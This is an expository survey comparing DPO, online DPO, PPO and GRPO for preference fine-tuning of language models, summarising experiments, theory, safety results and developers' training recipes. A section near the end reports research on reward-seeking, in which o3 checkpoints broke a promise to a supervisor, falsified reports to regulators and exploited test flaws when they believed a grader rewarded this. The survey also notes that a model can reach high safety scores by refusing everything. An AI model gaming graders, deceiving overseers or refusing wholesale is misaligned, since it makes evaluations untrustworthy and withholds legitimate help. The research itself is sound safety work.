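In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used artificial rewards to find out when fresh samples matter. In one task, the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference policy rarely wrote. In another, the best response was of average length for the dataset, which the reference policy often wrote. Both tasks used a reward model fitted to comparisons, but the true reward depended only on length, so it could be measured exactly.

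They first varied how many responses PPO collected before updating the policy. With larger batches, more updates used outdated responses. This slowed learning when short responses were best but made no significant difference when responses of average length were best. Fresh samples had a larger advantage in a third task, which also rewarded short responses but whose comparisons came mostly from a different distribution than the reference policy.

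DPO showed the same pattern. On both tasks that rewarded short responses, online DPO learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and produced better policies. On the task that rewarded average length, all methods performed about equally. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that online DPO can beat PPO because directly comparing two responses gives a less noisy signal than PPO's individual scores. They do not claim it always will, and length is a much simpler goal than helpfulness or honesty.

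Fresh samples also need to contain something the model can learn from. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared offline methods with a variant of GRPO for training models to solve school mathematics problems. With 0.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant scored slightly below the best offline methods and cost 46 times as much. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, against 49.8% for standard DPO. The larger model solved enough problems by itself to learn from its own correct answers.

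### How good does the judge have to be?

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, online DPO seemed to beat everything else. They trained the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and used the largest version as the judge. The offline runs used existing human comparisons. Human raters then compared the two models' responses:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
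|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Raters who compared four summaries of the same post preferred online DPO's 58% of the time. The other three methods, including RLHF, each won at most 7% of these comparisons, and the rest were ties. Online DPO's summaries were longer, but raters also scored them higher than the other methods' summaries of equal length.

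Much of this advantage came from the judge. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with smaller versions of PaLM 2, online DPO's win rate on the summarisation task fell sharply, according to another language model, Gemini Pro:

| Judge during training | Win rate against offline DPO | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Largest PaLM 2 | 82% | 87% |
| Small PaLM 2 | 47% | 64% |
| Smallest PaLM 2 (same size as the policy) | 36% | 50% |

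When the judge was no larger than the policy, new samples did not make up for the loss of human labels. Human raters saw a smaller difference, rating this version 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. The result also depends on the task and the policy. On helpful dialogue, a larger policy trained with the smallest judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

In a further run, Guo and colleagues trained a policy with online DPO, using the same reward model as in one of their reinforcement learning runs. It did better than the reinforcement learning policy, so the optimiser was not giving reinforcement learning an advantage. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with the online DPO policy trained with the large language model as its judge. Guo and colleagues suspect that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change. *When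 Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) raises the same concern about weak judges and suggests updating them continually during training.

Reducing the judge's opinion to a winner and a loser may also waste information. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that numerical scores from a language model agreed with human judgements more often than its pairwise choices did. The paper's method trains on those scores without reinforcement learning and outperformed both Guo's method and online RLHF.

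A reward model can be useful even without newly generated responses. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained Pythia models on dialogue comparisons labelled by a simulated annotator. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO, even though the reward model in the iterative runs was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO. That reward model was also better than DPO's implicit reward at judging newly generated responses, as Lin and colleagues had found on other data.

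Their alternative, DP3O, keeps the recorded responses and changes only the labels. It first trains an explicit preference model on the comparisons, then trains the policy on labels that mix each recorded choice with the probability the preference model assigns to it. If a rater chose a response that the model gives only a 60% chance of being preferred, the policy learns to favor that response less strongly than it would after a clear-cut choice. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

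This suggests that much of the benefit of iterative DPO comes from the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO did much worse than online DPO even with the same judge. The two findings are compatible because three rounds collect new comparisons far less often than a refresh after every update. DP3O can also use a different language model as its judge, which may contribute knowledge that the comparisons do not contain.

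### What the theory guarantees

Shi and colleagues show why online DPO can behave like RLHF. For a pair of responses, let $a$ be the true difference in reward and $b$ the difference in the policy's implicit rewards. If the policy samples both responses, the RLHF objective corrects the policy in proportion to $a - b$. The DPO loss corrects it in proportion to

$$\sigma(a) - \sigma(b) \approx \sigma'(b)\,(a - b)$$

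The factor $\sigma'(b)$ is the slope of the logistic curve, which is small when $b$ is far from zero. DPO therefore learns too slowly from pairs that the policy already thinks are very unequal. A suitable sampler can compensate by drawing each pair more often in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(b)} = 2 + e^{b} + e^{-b}$$

The sampler sometimes draws both responses from the current policy. At other times it draws one from a version of the policy moved slightly further from the reference and the other from a version moved slightly closer to it. The average gradient of the online DPO loss then approximates the gradient of the RLHF objective.

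The approximation gets worse as rewards grow. If $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, DPO's correction with the sampler is 88% of RLHF's. Multiplying both differences by 0.4 raises that percentage to 98%, and multiplying them by 4 lowers it to 44%. This fits the small simulation described earlier, where RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew as Shi and colleagues raised the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4.

Shi and colleagues prove that even this sampler cannot always close the gap to RLHF when only the policy class is too weak. In the earlier example with two equally good apologies, the updates from fresh samples cancel out at the reference policy, as they do offline.

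With $\beta = 0.1$, however, a small random shift towards one apology upsets this balance. The policy writes that apology more often, which strengthens the push towards it, and training continues to almost the same score as RLHF. In this example, at least, the noise of real training would help online DPO. But RLHF kept an advantage in the simulation with half of the policy's layers frozen, so noise does not always close the gap.

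Online DPO can also beat both offline DPO and RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the reward class and policy class match but are both too weak. Offline training is then least accurate where the dataset has few comparisons. Online DPO learns from the policy's current outputs, so it can be accurate where accuracy matters most. The comparison somewhat favors online DPO, which receives new labels based on the true preferences, while RLHF keeps a reward model fitted to the old labels. Refitting that reward model on new comparisons could give RLHF a similar benefit.

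### The cost in labels and computing

With true labels for every new response, online training can need far fewer comparisons. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove this for policies built from weighted features, assuming the class contains the ideal policy. Each round of training moves the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch of responses is more informative. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need numbers of comparisons of order

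$$\text{online: } C \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy may cover the ideal one. For an error of 0.01, the factor multiplying $C$ is about 5 online and 10,000 offline, ignoring constants. The offline figure is a lower limit for the hardest problems and applies to any method that learns only from the starting policy's responses, including RLHF with a fixed reward model. The advantage would not carry over fully to a judge trained on the old comparisons, because its errors would remain however many responses it labelled.

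An experiment outside language modelling shows a similar pattern. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, with a fixed number of queries to the judge. With 100 queries, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO scored 0.71 on a standard measure of structural similarity, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every query budget.

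Even so, collecting human labels during training is rarely practical. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates to change their model's behaviour visibly. Those updates took about 256,000 samples, nearly three times as many as the human comparisons that Swamy and colleagues used. It is also hard to save labels by choosing pairs cleverly. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection strategies for online DPO under a fixed labelling budget and found little reason to prefer them to random choice.

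Most developers who train online would therefore use a reward model or a language model as the judge. This requires extra computing, because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training and the judge has to score them. Online DPO with a reward model still needs one fewer network in memory than PPO, because it has no value function. Each update uses only two responses per prompt, while GRPO usually trains on a larger group. Semi-online DPO saves more time because many machines can generate responses in parallel between refreshes. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues could wait 100 updates between refreshes without losing accuracy, but on chat that interval made training unstable.

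Online training also brings back some difficulties that DPO was meant to avoid. In the same experiments, DPO runs often diverged suddenly until the researchers adjusted the optimiser. On mathematics, responses sometimes became extremely short when the reference policy stayed fixed, and the online policies' responses became much less varied. On chat, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Training on chat alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47% to 35%, because it rewarded good chat responses and did not test mathematics.

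## Which method gives better-aligned models in direct comparisons?

Most head-to-head studies compare offline DPO with PPO trained against a learned reward model. Their results show which method gives the better model when researchers use each in its usual form. They rarely show whether the reward model, the fresh samples or the optimiser causes the difference, because all three change at once.

### The first experiments favoured DPO

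In the first of three experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and compared each policy's reward with its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores. Because that version had no learned reward whose errors it could exploit, it must have fallen short because PPO did not optimise well.

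In the second experiment, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarised Reddit posts. When summaries were sampled at temperature zero, meaning the model always picked the most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At high temperatures, PPO could do as badly as the base model, while DPO got worse by much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

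Human raters compared the two methods' summaries directly and chose DPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did.

The third experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model without fine-tuning. As a substitute for PPO, they generated 128 responses to each prompt and had a reward model pick the best. DPO did about as well as this computationally demanding procedure or better. DPO can therefore compete with a strong method that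 uses a reward model, but this experiment did not compare it with PPO.

### Better PPO settings reversed the result

Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO had done badly in academic comparisons because of how researchers ran it. They started from a standard implementation with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another:

- **Advantage normalisation.** The advantage is the amount by which a response beats the value function's estimate. Putting all the advantages in a batch on a common scale stops a few extreme scores from dominating the update.
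- **Larger batches.** Averaging over more responses makes each update less noisy.
- **A moving reference policy.** The reference slowly follows the policy during training, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point.

These changes mattered most for programming. The table shows how often a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, within five attempts.

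| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, standard implementation | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4% |

Tuning PPO turned a 16-point loss to iterative DPO into a 10-point win. On HH-RLHF, tuning had little effect, raising PPO's score on a separate reward model from 0.706 to 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO. Tuned PPO also updates its reference model during training, which changes what it optimises. The equivalence between PPO and DPO assumes that both use the same fixed reference, so part of PPO's lead may come from a looser constraint.

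With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on each kind of task. In tests on HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. Iterative DPO lost to PPO by a slightly smaller margin, 36% to 28%.

The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the fine-tuned starting model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none. The offline DPO model had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on its own attempts, and much of its output was meaningless code. Likelihood displacement may be the cause, since it tends to do the most harm where few responses are correct.

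Online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics with an automatic checker in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, so the programming results do not show that the DPO loss fails whenever a program checks the answers. For APPS, Xu and colleagues drew only five attempts per problem from the base model, and when all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. These pairs reflected the model being trained less closely than the pairs in online DPO do. Both methods in the APPS experiments also learned from real test results rather than from human preferences or a learned reward model.

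### Better data raised scores more than a better algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a broader comparison with Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, then with both DPO and PPO on five of them. In this second comparison, PPO used a reward model the same size as the policy, trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, and took its prompts from the same dataset. They scored each model by its average over 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

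PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the dataset. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 with one set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The starting model scored 56.8, so DPO lowered the score by 5.3 points with the worst dataset and raised it by 4.2 with the best. PPO also left the model worse than before preference training when it used an older set of Chatbot Arena votes.

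UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model that rated qualities such as helpfulness and honesty separately. Ivison and colleagues found that averaging these ratings worked better than asking for one overall judgement. They also concluded that choosing well between two responses mattered more than the quality of the responses themselves.

In this study, the difference in average scores between the best and worst of the five datasets was 6.3 points for both DPO and PPO. These averages don't support the claim that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites the study, among others, as evidence for it. The safety experiments by Xu and colleagues, discussed below, support the claim better.

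### Comparisons from 2026

Newer comparisons don't consistently favor one method. *ProMedical* (2026) compared three methods on medical questions, using the same scoring rubric to produce all training signals. DPO, which learned from fixed pairs, reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for PPO and 76.4% for GRPO. The paper attributes DPO's lower accuracy to its fixed data, which give the model no chance to correct its own reasoning. But GRPO's lead over PPO was about as large as PPO's lead over DPO, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered about as much as the choice between reinforcement learning and DPO.

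Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small open models on UltraFeedback with six methods: DPO, PPO, GRPO, SimPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) and ORPO (which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term). GPT-5.4-mini scored the models on MT-Bench. PPO did better than DPO on SmolLM3, DPO did better on Llama 3.2, and the two were almost equal on Qwen3.

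DPO, PPO and GRPO each changed every model's score by at most 0.15 points out of ten. Each score is an average of 80 marked answers. If the marks had a standard deviation of 2.5, each average would have a standard error of about 0.28, so the differences could easily be chance. The models had also already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, which left little room for a difference to appear. The clearest result was that ORPO cut Llama 3.2's score from 6.33 to 2.12.

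The table gives the main numbers from all these studies. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and the other figures are percentages or averages of percentage scores.

| Study | Starting model | Measure | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-J 6B | Reddit summaries, win rate against human-written ones | 61 | 57 | – |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-J 6B | News summaries, win rate against human-written ones | 36 | 26 | – |
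| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Dialogue, share of direct comparisons won | 30 | 42 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Safe answers, with filtered data for DPO | 95.8 | 99.5 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B | CodeContests problems solved | 0 | 22.4 | – |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | 11 benchmarks, mean over five datasets | 57.7 | 58.4 | – |
| Ivison and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 11 benchmarks, UltraFeedback | 64.1 | 64.9 | – |
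| *ProMedical* | Not comparable with the others | Medical accuracy | 72.1 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Sinha and colleagues | SmolLM3 3B | MT-Bench | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 7.39 | 7.37 | 7.35 |

In the comparison by He and colleagues described earlier, which of these three methods did best depended on the judge, but their hybrid, Ultra-DPO, came first with both judges.

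Sinha and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. DPO lowered the classifier's accuracy on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, while PPO left it about the same and GRPO raised it. The researchers link DPO's effect to its offline training, but SimPO is also offline and changed the accuracy as little as PPO did. The classifier's accuracy also did not predict behaviour, since Llama 3.2 scored higher on MT-Bench after DPO than after PPO or GRPO.

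### Why the winner changes between studies

Tuning probably explains part of the reversal between 2023 and 2024. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$, and DPO still beat PPO on summarisation. A team that had stopped at the standard PPO implementation would have concluded that DPO was better on APPS too. Working with little tuning is a real advantage for DPO because it makes a good policy easier to get, but it does not improve the best policy DPO can reach. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO can also gain from tuning.

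PPO's results also depend on its reward model. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Using the larger model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model raised the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. After PPO training, the policies' average scores were almost the same, at 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller. Most of the remaining gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

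The comparison with equal sizes is fairer because a larger reward model brings in outside knowledge. A higher score on a reward-model benchmark doesn't guarantee a better policy. Adding more preference datasets raised the smaller reward model's score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly lower than before.

Another possible advantage of PPO is that it can train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from the GSM8K training set with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture, however, lowered the overall average slightly for Tülu 2 and from 65.8 to 58.9 for Llama 3. Extra prompts cannot explain PPO's lead of 0.7 points, because both methods used the same prompts in that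 comparison. In the summarisation experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, PPO had extra Reddit prompts and still did worse than DPO.

Length can distort any comparison judged by a model. GPT-4, for example, tends to favor long summaries. Raheja and Pochhi describe length exploitation as a problem for all preference-learning methods. A judge with this bias gives an advantage to whichever method produces longer answers in a given experiment. Some benchmarks correct for length, but the correction removes only the average effect and leaves other habits that a judge may overvalue, such as a confident tone.

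### Do these scores measure alignment?

Several of the benchmarks measure ability more than alignment. A model that solves more programming problems is more useful, but it isn't necessarily more honest or less willing to help with a crime. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, PPO's lead over DPO came from coding (2.9 points) and reasoning (1.3 points). Across the other four categories, PPO averaged 0.05 points lower. The reasoning gain may have come from the PPO models being far more likely to write out intermediate steps before answering.

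Win rates are a closer measure of alignment because they show whether a judge likes the response. But a judge can like a response for bad reasons. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model longer with PPO, its win rate on AlpacaEval kept improving while its scores fell on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words.

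If alignment means safe and honest behaviour, the more relevant tests measure harmful answers, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to misuse. Two of the studies above included some of these tests.

### Harmful answers

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, where each response has labels for both helpfulness and safety. For each pair, they chose the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They scored the results with two evaluation models released with the dataset. The helpfulness scores are relative to another model from the dataset's creators, so a negative score means less helpful than that model.

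| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
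| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Some versions of DPO produced a safe model and others a helpful one, but none produced a model that was both. For the safest offline version, filtering had removed all the pairs of two safe responses, which were the pairs that taught helpfulness. A model can easily reach a high safety rate by refusing everything, so the second column is needed. PPO scored well on both safety and helpfulness without any filtering.

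The gains from filtering are consistent with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which training on pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals made a model refuse less. PPO may not need filtering because its reward model can learn to give unsafe responses low scores from the pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response.

This experiment is the strongest evidence in these studies that RLHF can give a safer model than offline DPO, but it has two weaknesses. PPO trains against a learned scoring model, and an evaluation that uses another scoring model could overstate PPO's performance because the two scoring models may share errors. Iterative DPO also reached the same safety rate as PPO, so the DPO loss did not prevent the model from becoming as safe, though the model's helpfulness stayed low.

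The safety tests used by Ivison and colleagues gave a much smaller difference. One was ToxiGen, which measures hateful text about particular groups. The other was XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones that look unsafe. PPO's mean lead over five datasets was 2.3 points, but nearly all of it came from one dataset:

| Training data | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
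|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

The starting model scored 91.8 for safety. Training on Chatbot Arena data lowered that score with both methods, and the drop was twice as large with DPO as with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. If so, PPO's model may have been safer because it learned the volunteers' preferences less fully than DPO's did. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

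### Truthfulness, sycophancy and misuse

Neither method was consistently better. On truthfulness, DPO did better with four of the five datasets, and by 2.5 points on average. The exception was UltraFeedback, which gave the best models overall. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, DPO scored 71.4, while PPO scored 69.6 with a reward model the same size as the policy and 72.8 with a larger one.

The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model avoids repeating popular errors. It does not measure whether the model lies when lying would benefit it, which is closer to what people mean by honesty. Neither study tested sycophancy. Their safety tests used plain requests, rather than the disguised or repeated requests that someone determined to get past a refusal would use, so they are weak evidence about misuse.

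### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to please its grader?

Good scores from models trained by reinforcement learning may also be misleading. This training rewards responses that a grader approves of, so a model could learn either to do what its developers intend or to work out what the grader will approve and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act alike, and ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

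In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe the grader's preferences as fact. One copy learns that the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer wants the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction each believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the original model was.

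The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. If the documents also state that users prefer a different style, that assumption can't explain why the model adopts the grader's.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

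| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

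Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. The gap in the grader's favour on one coding choice then rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Reward-seeking would undermine the benchmark comparisons. A model that tries to please graders should do well on any test that it recognises as a test, including tests of safety and honesty. A safety score of 99.5% is therefore less reassuring if it depends on the model believing that it is being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that even a perfect grader would not remove the danger, because the model might behave differently where nobody is grading.

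Unlike the RLHF experiments above, the o3 run aimed at capabilities, not at a reward fitted to human comparisons. Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewards for outcomes are the main cause of reward-seeking. A short RLHF run with a KL penalty gives a model less opportunity to learn to seek reward. The study is therefore evidence about a risk of large-scale reinforcement learning, and only indirect evidence about RLHF.

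It also leaves open whether DPO has the same effect, because the models that Højmark and colleagues describe were trained with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. There is some reason to expect less reward-seeking from offline DPO. No grader scores the policy's responses during training, so the policy cannot discover by trial and error what a grader misses. But a judge still labels the dataset, and the policy can learn the judge's visible biases from those labels.

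Reward-seeking also doesn't require reinforcement learning. To check their method, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning alone to build a model that tries to please its grader. They told gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, then fine-tuned it on examples in which it had done so, with the instruction removed. They selected those examples on purpose, but a preference dataset could contain similar ones by accident if a reward-seeking model wrote the responses.

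Online DPO with a reward model exposes the policy to a grader in much the same way as PPO does. A useful experiment would therefore be to train the same starting model with offline DPO, online DPO and PPO on the same comparisons, and to measure reward-seeking at several points in each run. If reward-seeking grew under online DPO and PPO but not under offline DPO, the cause would be the grading of fresh responses rather than the reinforcement learning optimiser.

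## Which method do developers use for released models?

Some developers publish the training recipes for their released models. These recipes shifted from PPO to DPO around 2024. Since 2025, reinforcement learning has again become a major part of them, though often with rewards that do not come from human preferences.

### From PPO to repeated rounds of DPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model fitted to human rankings, and PPO, which set the pattern for later models. Meta chose DPO instead of PPO for Llama 3, a family of open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In each round, people compared responses from Meta's recent models, and Meta used mainly the latest comparisons for DPO, so the data resembled what the model being trained was likely to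 write. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

Meta still trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, and used it to select the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt. The selected responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the reward model had already shaped the policy before DPO began.

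Meta also changed the DPO loss. Tokens that mark the format of a conversation appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this made some models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly, so it left those tokens out of the loss. It also added a supervised term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, partly to prevent the likelihood displacement described earlier. Llama 3 is therefore much stronger evidence for DPO with fresh human comparisons and a modified loss than for a single offline run of the original method.

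### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, added a reinforcement learning stage after DPO. Tülu 3 is a set of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Its last stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

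This is the RLHF objective, but a program replaces the reward model. The program checks whether the answer to a math problem matches the known answer, or whether a response follows a precise instruction. The training set had about 30,000 such prompts.

A weak KL penalty does less harm when the reward comes from a reliable checker. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts. A policy that always solves it can have a KL divergence from the reference as low as $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value for the final 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty is only 0.7 and the reward is 10, so the ideal policy solves the problem practically every time. With a learned reward model, the same penalty would let the policy move just as far towards responses that the reward model overrates.

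Lambert and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, adding a reward model's scores to the checkable reward gave worse results than the checkable reward alone. Training on checkable rewards could still cause over-optimisation. As policies moved further from their starting point, their average score across all benchmarks usually fell.

Developers can choose the kind of reward separately from the algorithm. Tülu 3 was trained on checkable answers with PPO, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, was trained on them with GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained models on checkable answers with DPO. DeepSeek-R1's success shows that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning where correctness is easy to verify. It is weak evidence that PPO or GRPO would beat DPO when the reward is a learned model of what people prefer, because errors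 in that model are the main danger in RLHF.

### What the DPO stage added

The Allen Institute also built Olmo 3, which comes in "Think" versions that reason at length before answering and "Instruct" versions that answer directly. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the same order of stages as in Tülu 3. Both reports give scores after each stage:

| Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
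|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | Average of nine benchmarks | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Tülu 3 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

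DPO raised Tülu 3's average benchmark score by 2.7 points, but about four fifths of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2. The mean gain across the other eight benchmarks was 0.6 points. GPT-4o labelled the training pairs by rating responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Since a language model also judges AlpacaEval 2, some of the improvement may reflect preferences that the two models share. About four fifths of the gain from later reinforcement learning came from MATH, where DPO had lowered the score.

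Olmo 3 Think uses DPO mainly to improve reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues built its 200,000 preference pairs by taking every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model of the same family. They assumed that the larger model reasons better, and nobody judged the pairs. In a test on a development version, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Although the model could no longer improve by imitating the larger Qwen model, it could still learn from the contrast between the two Qwen models' responses.

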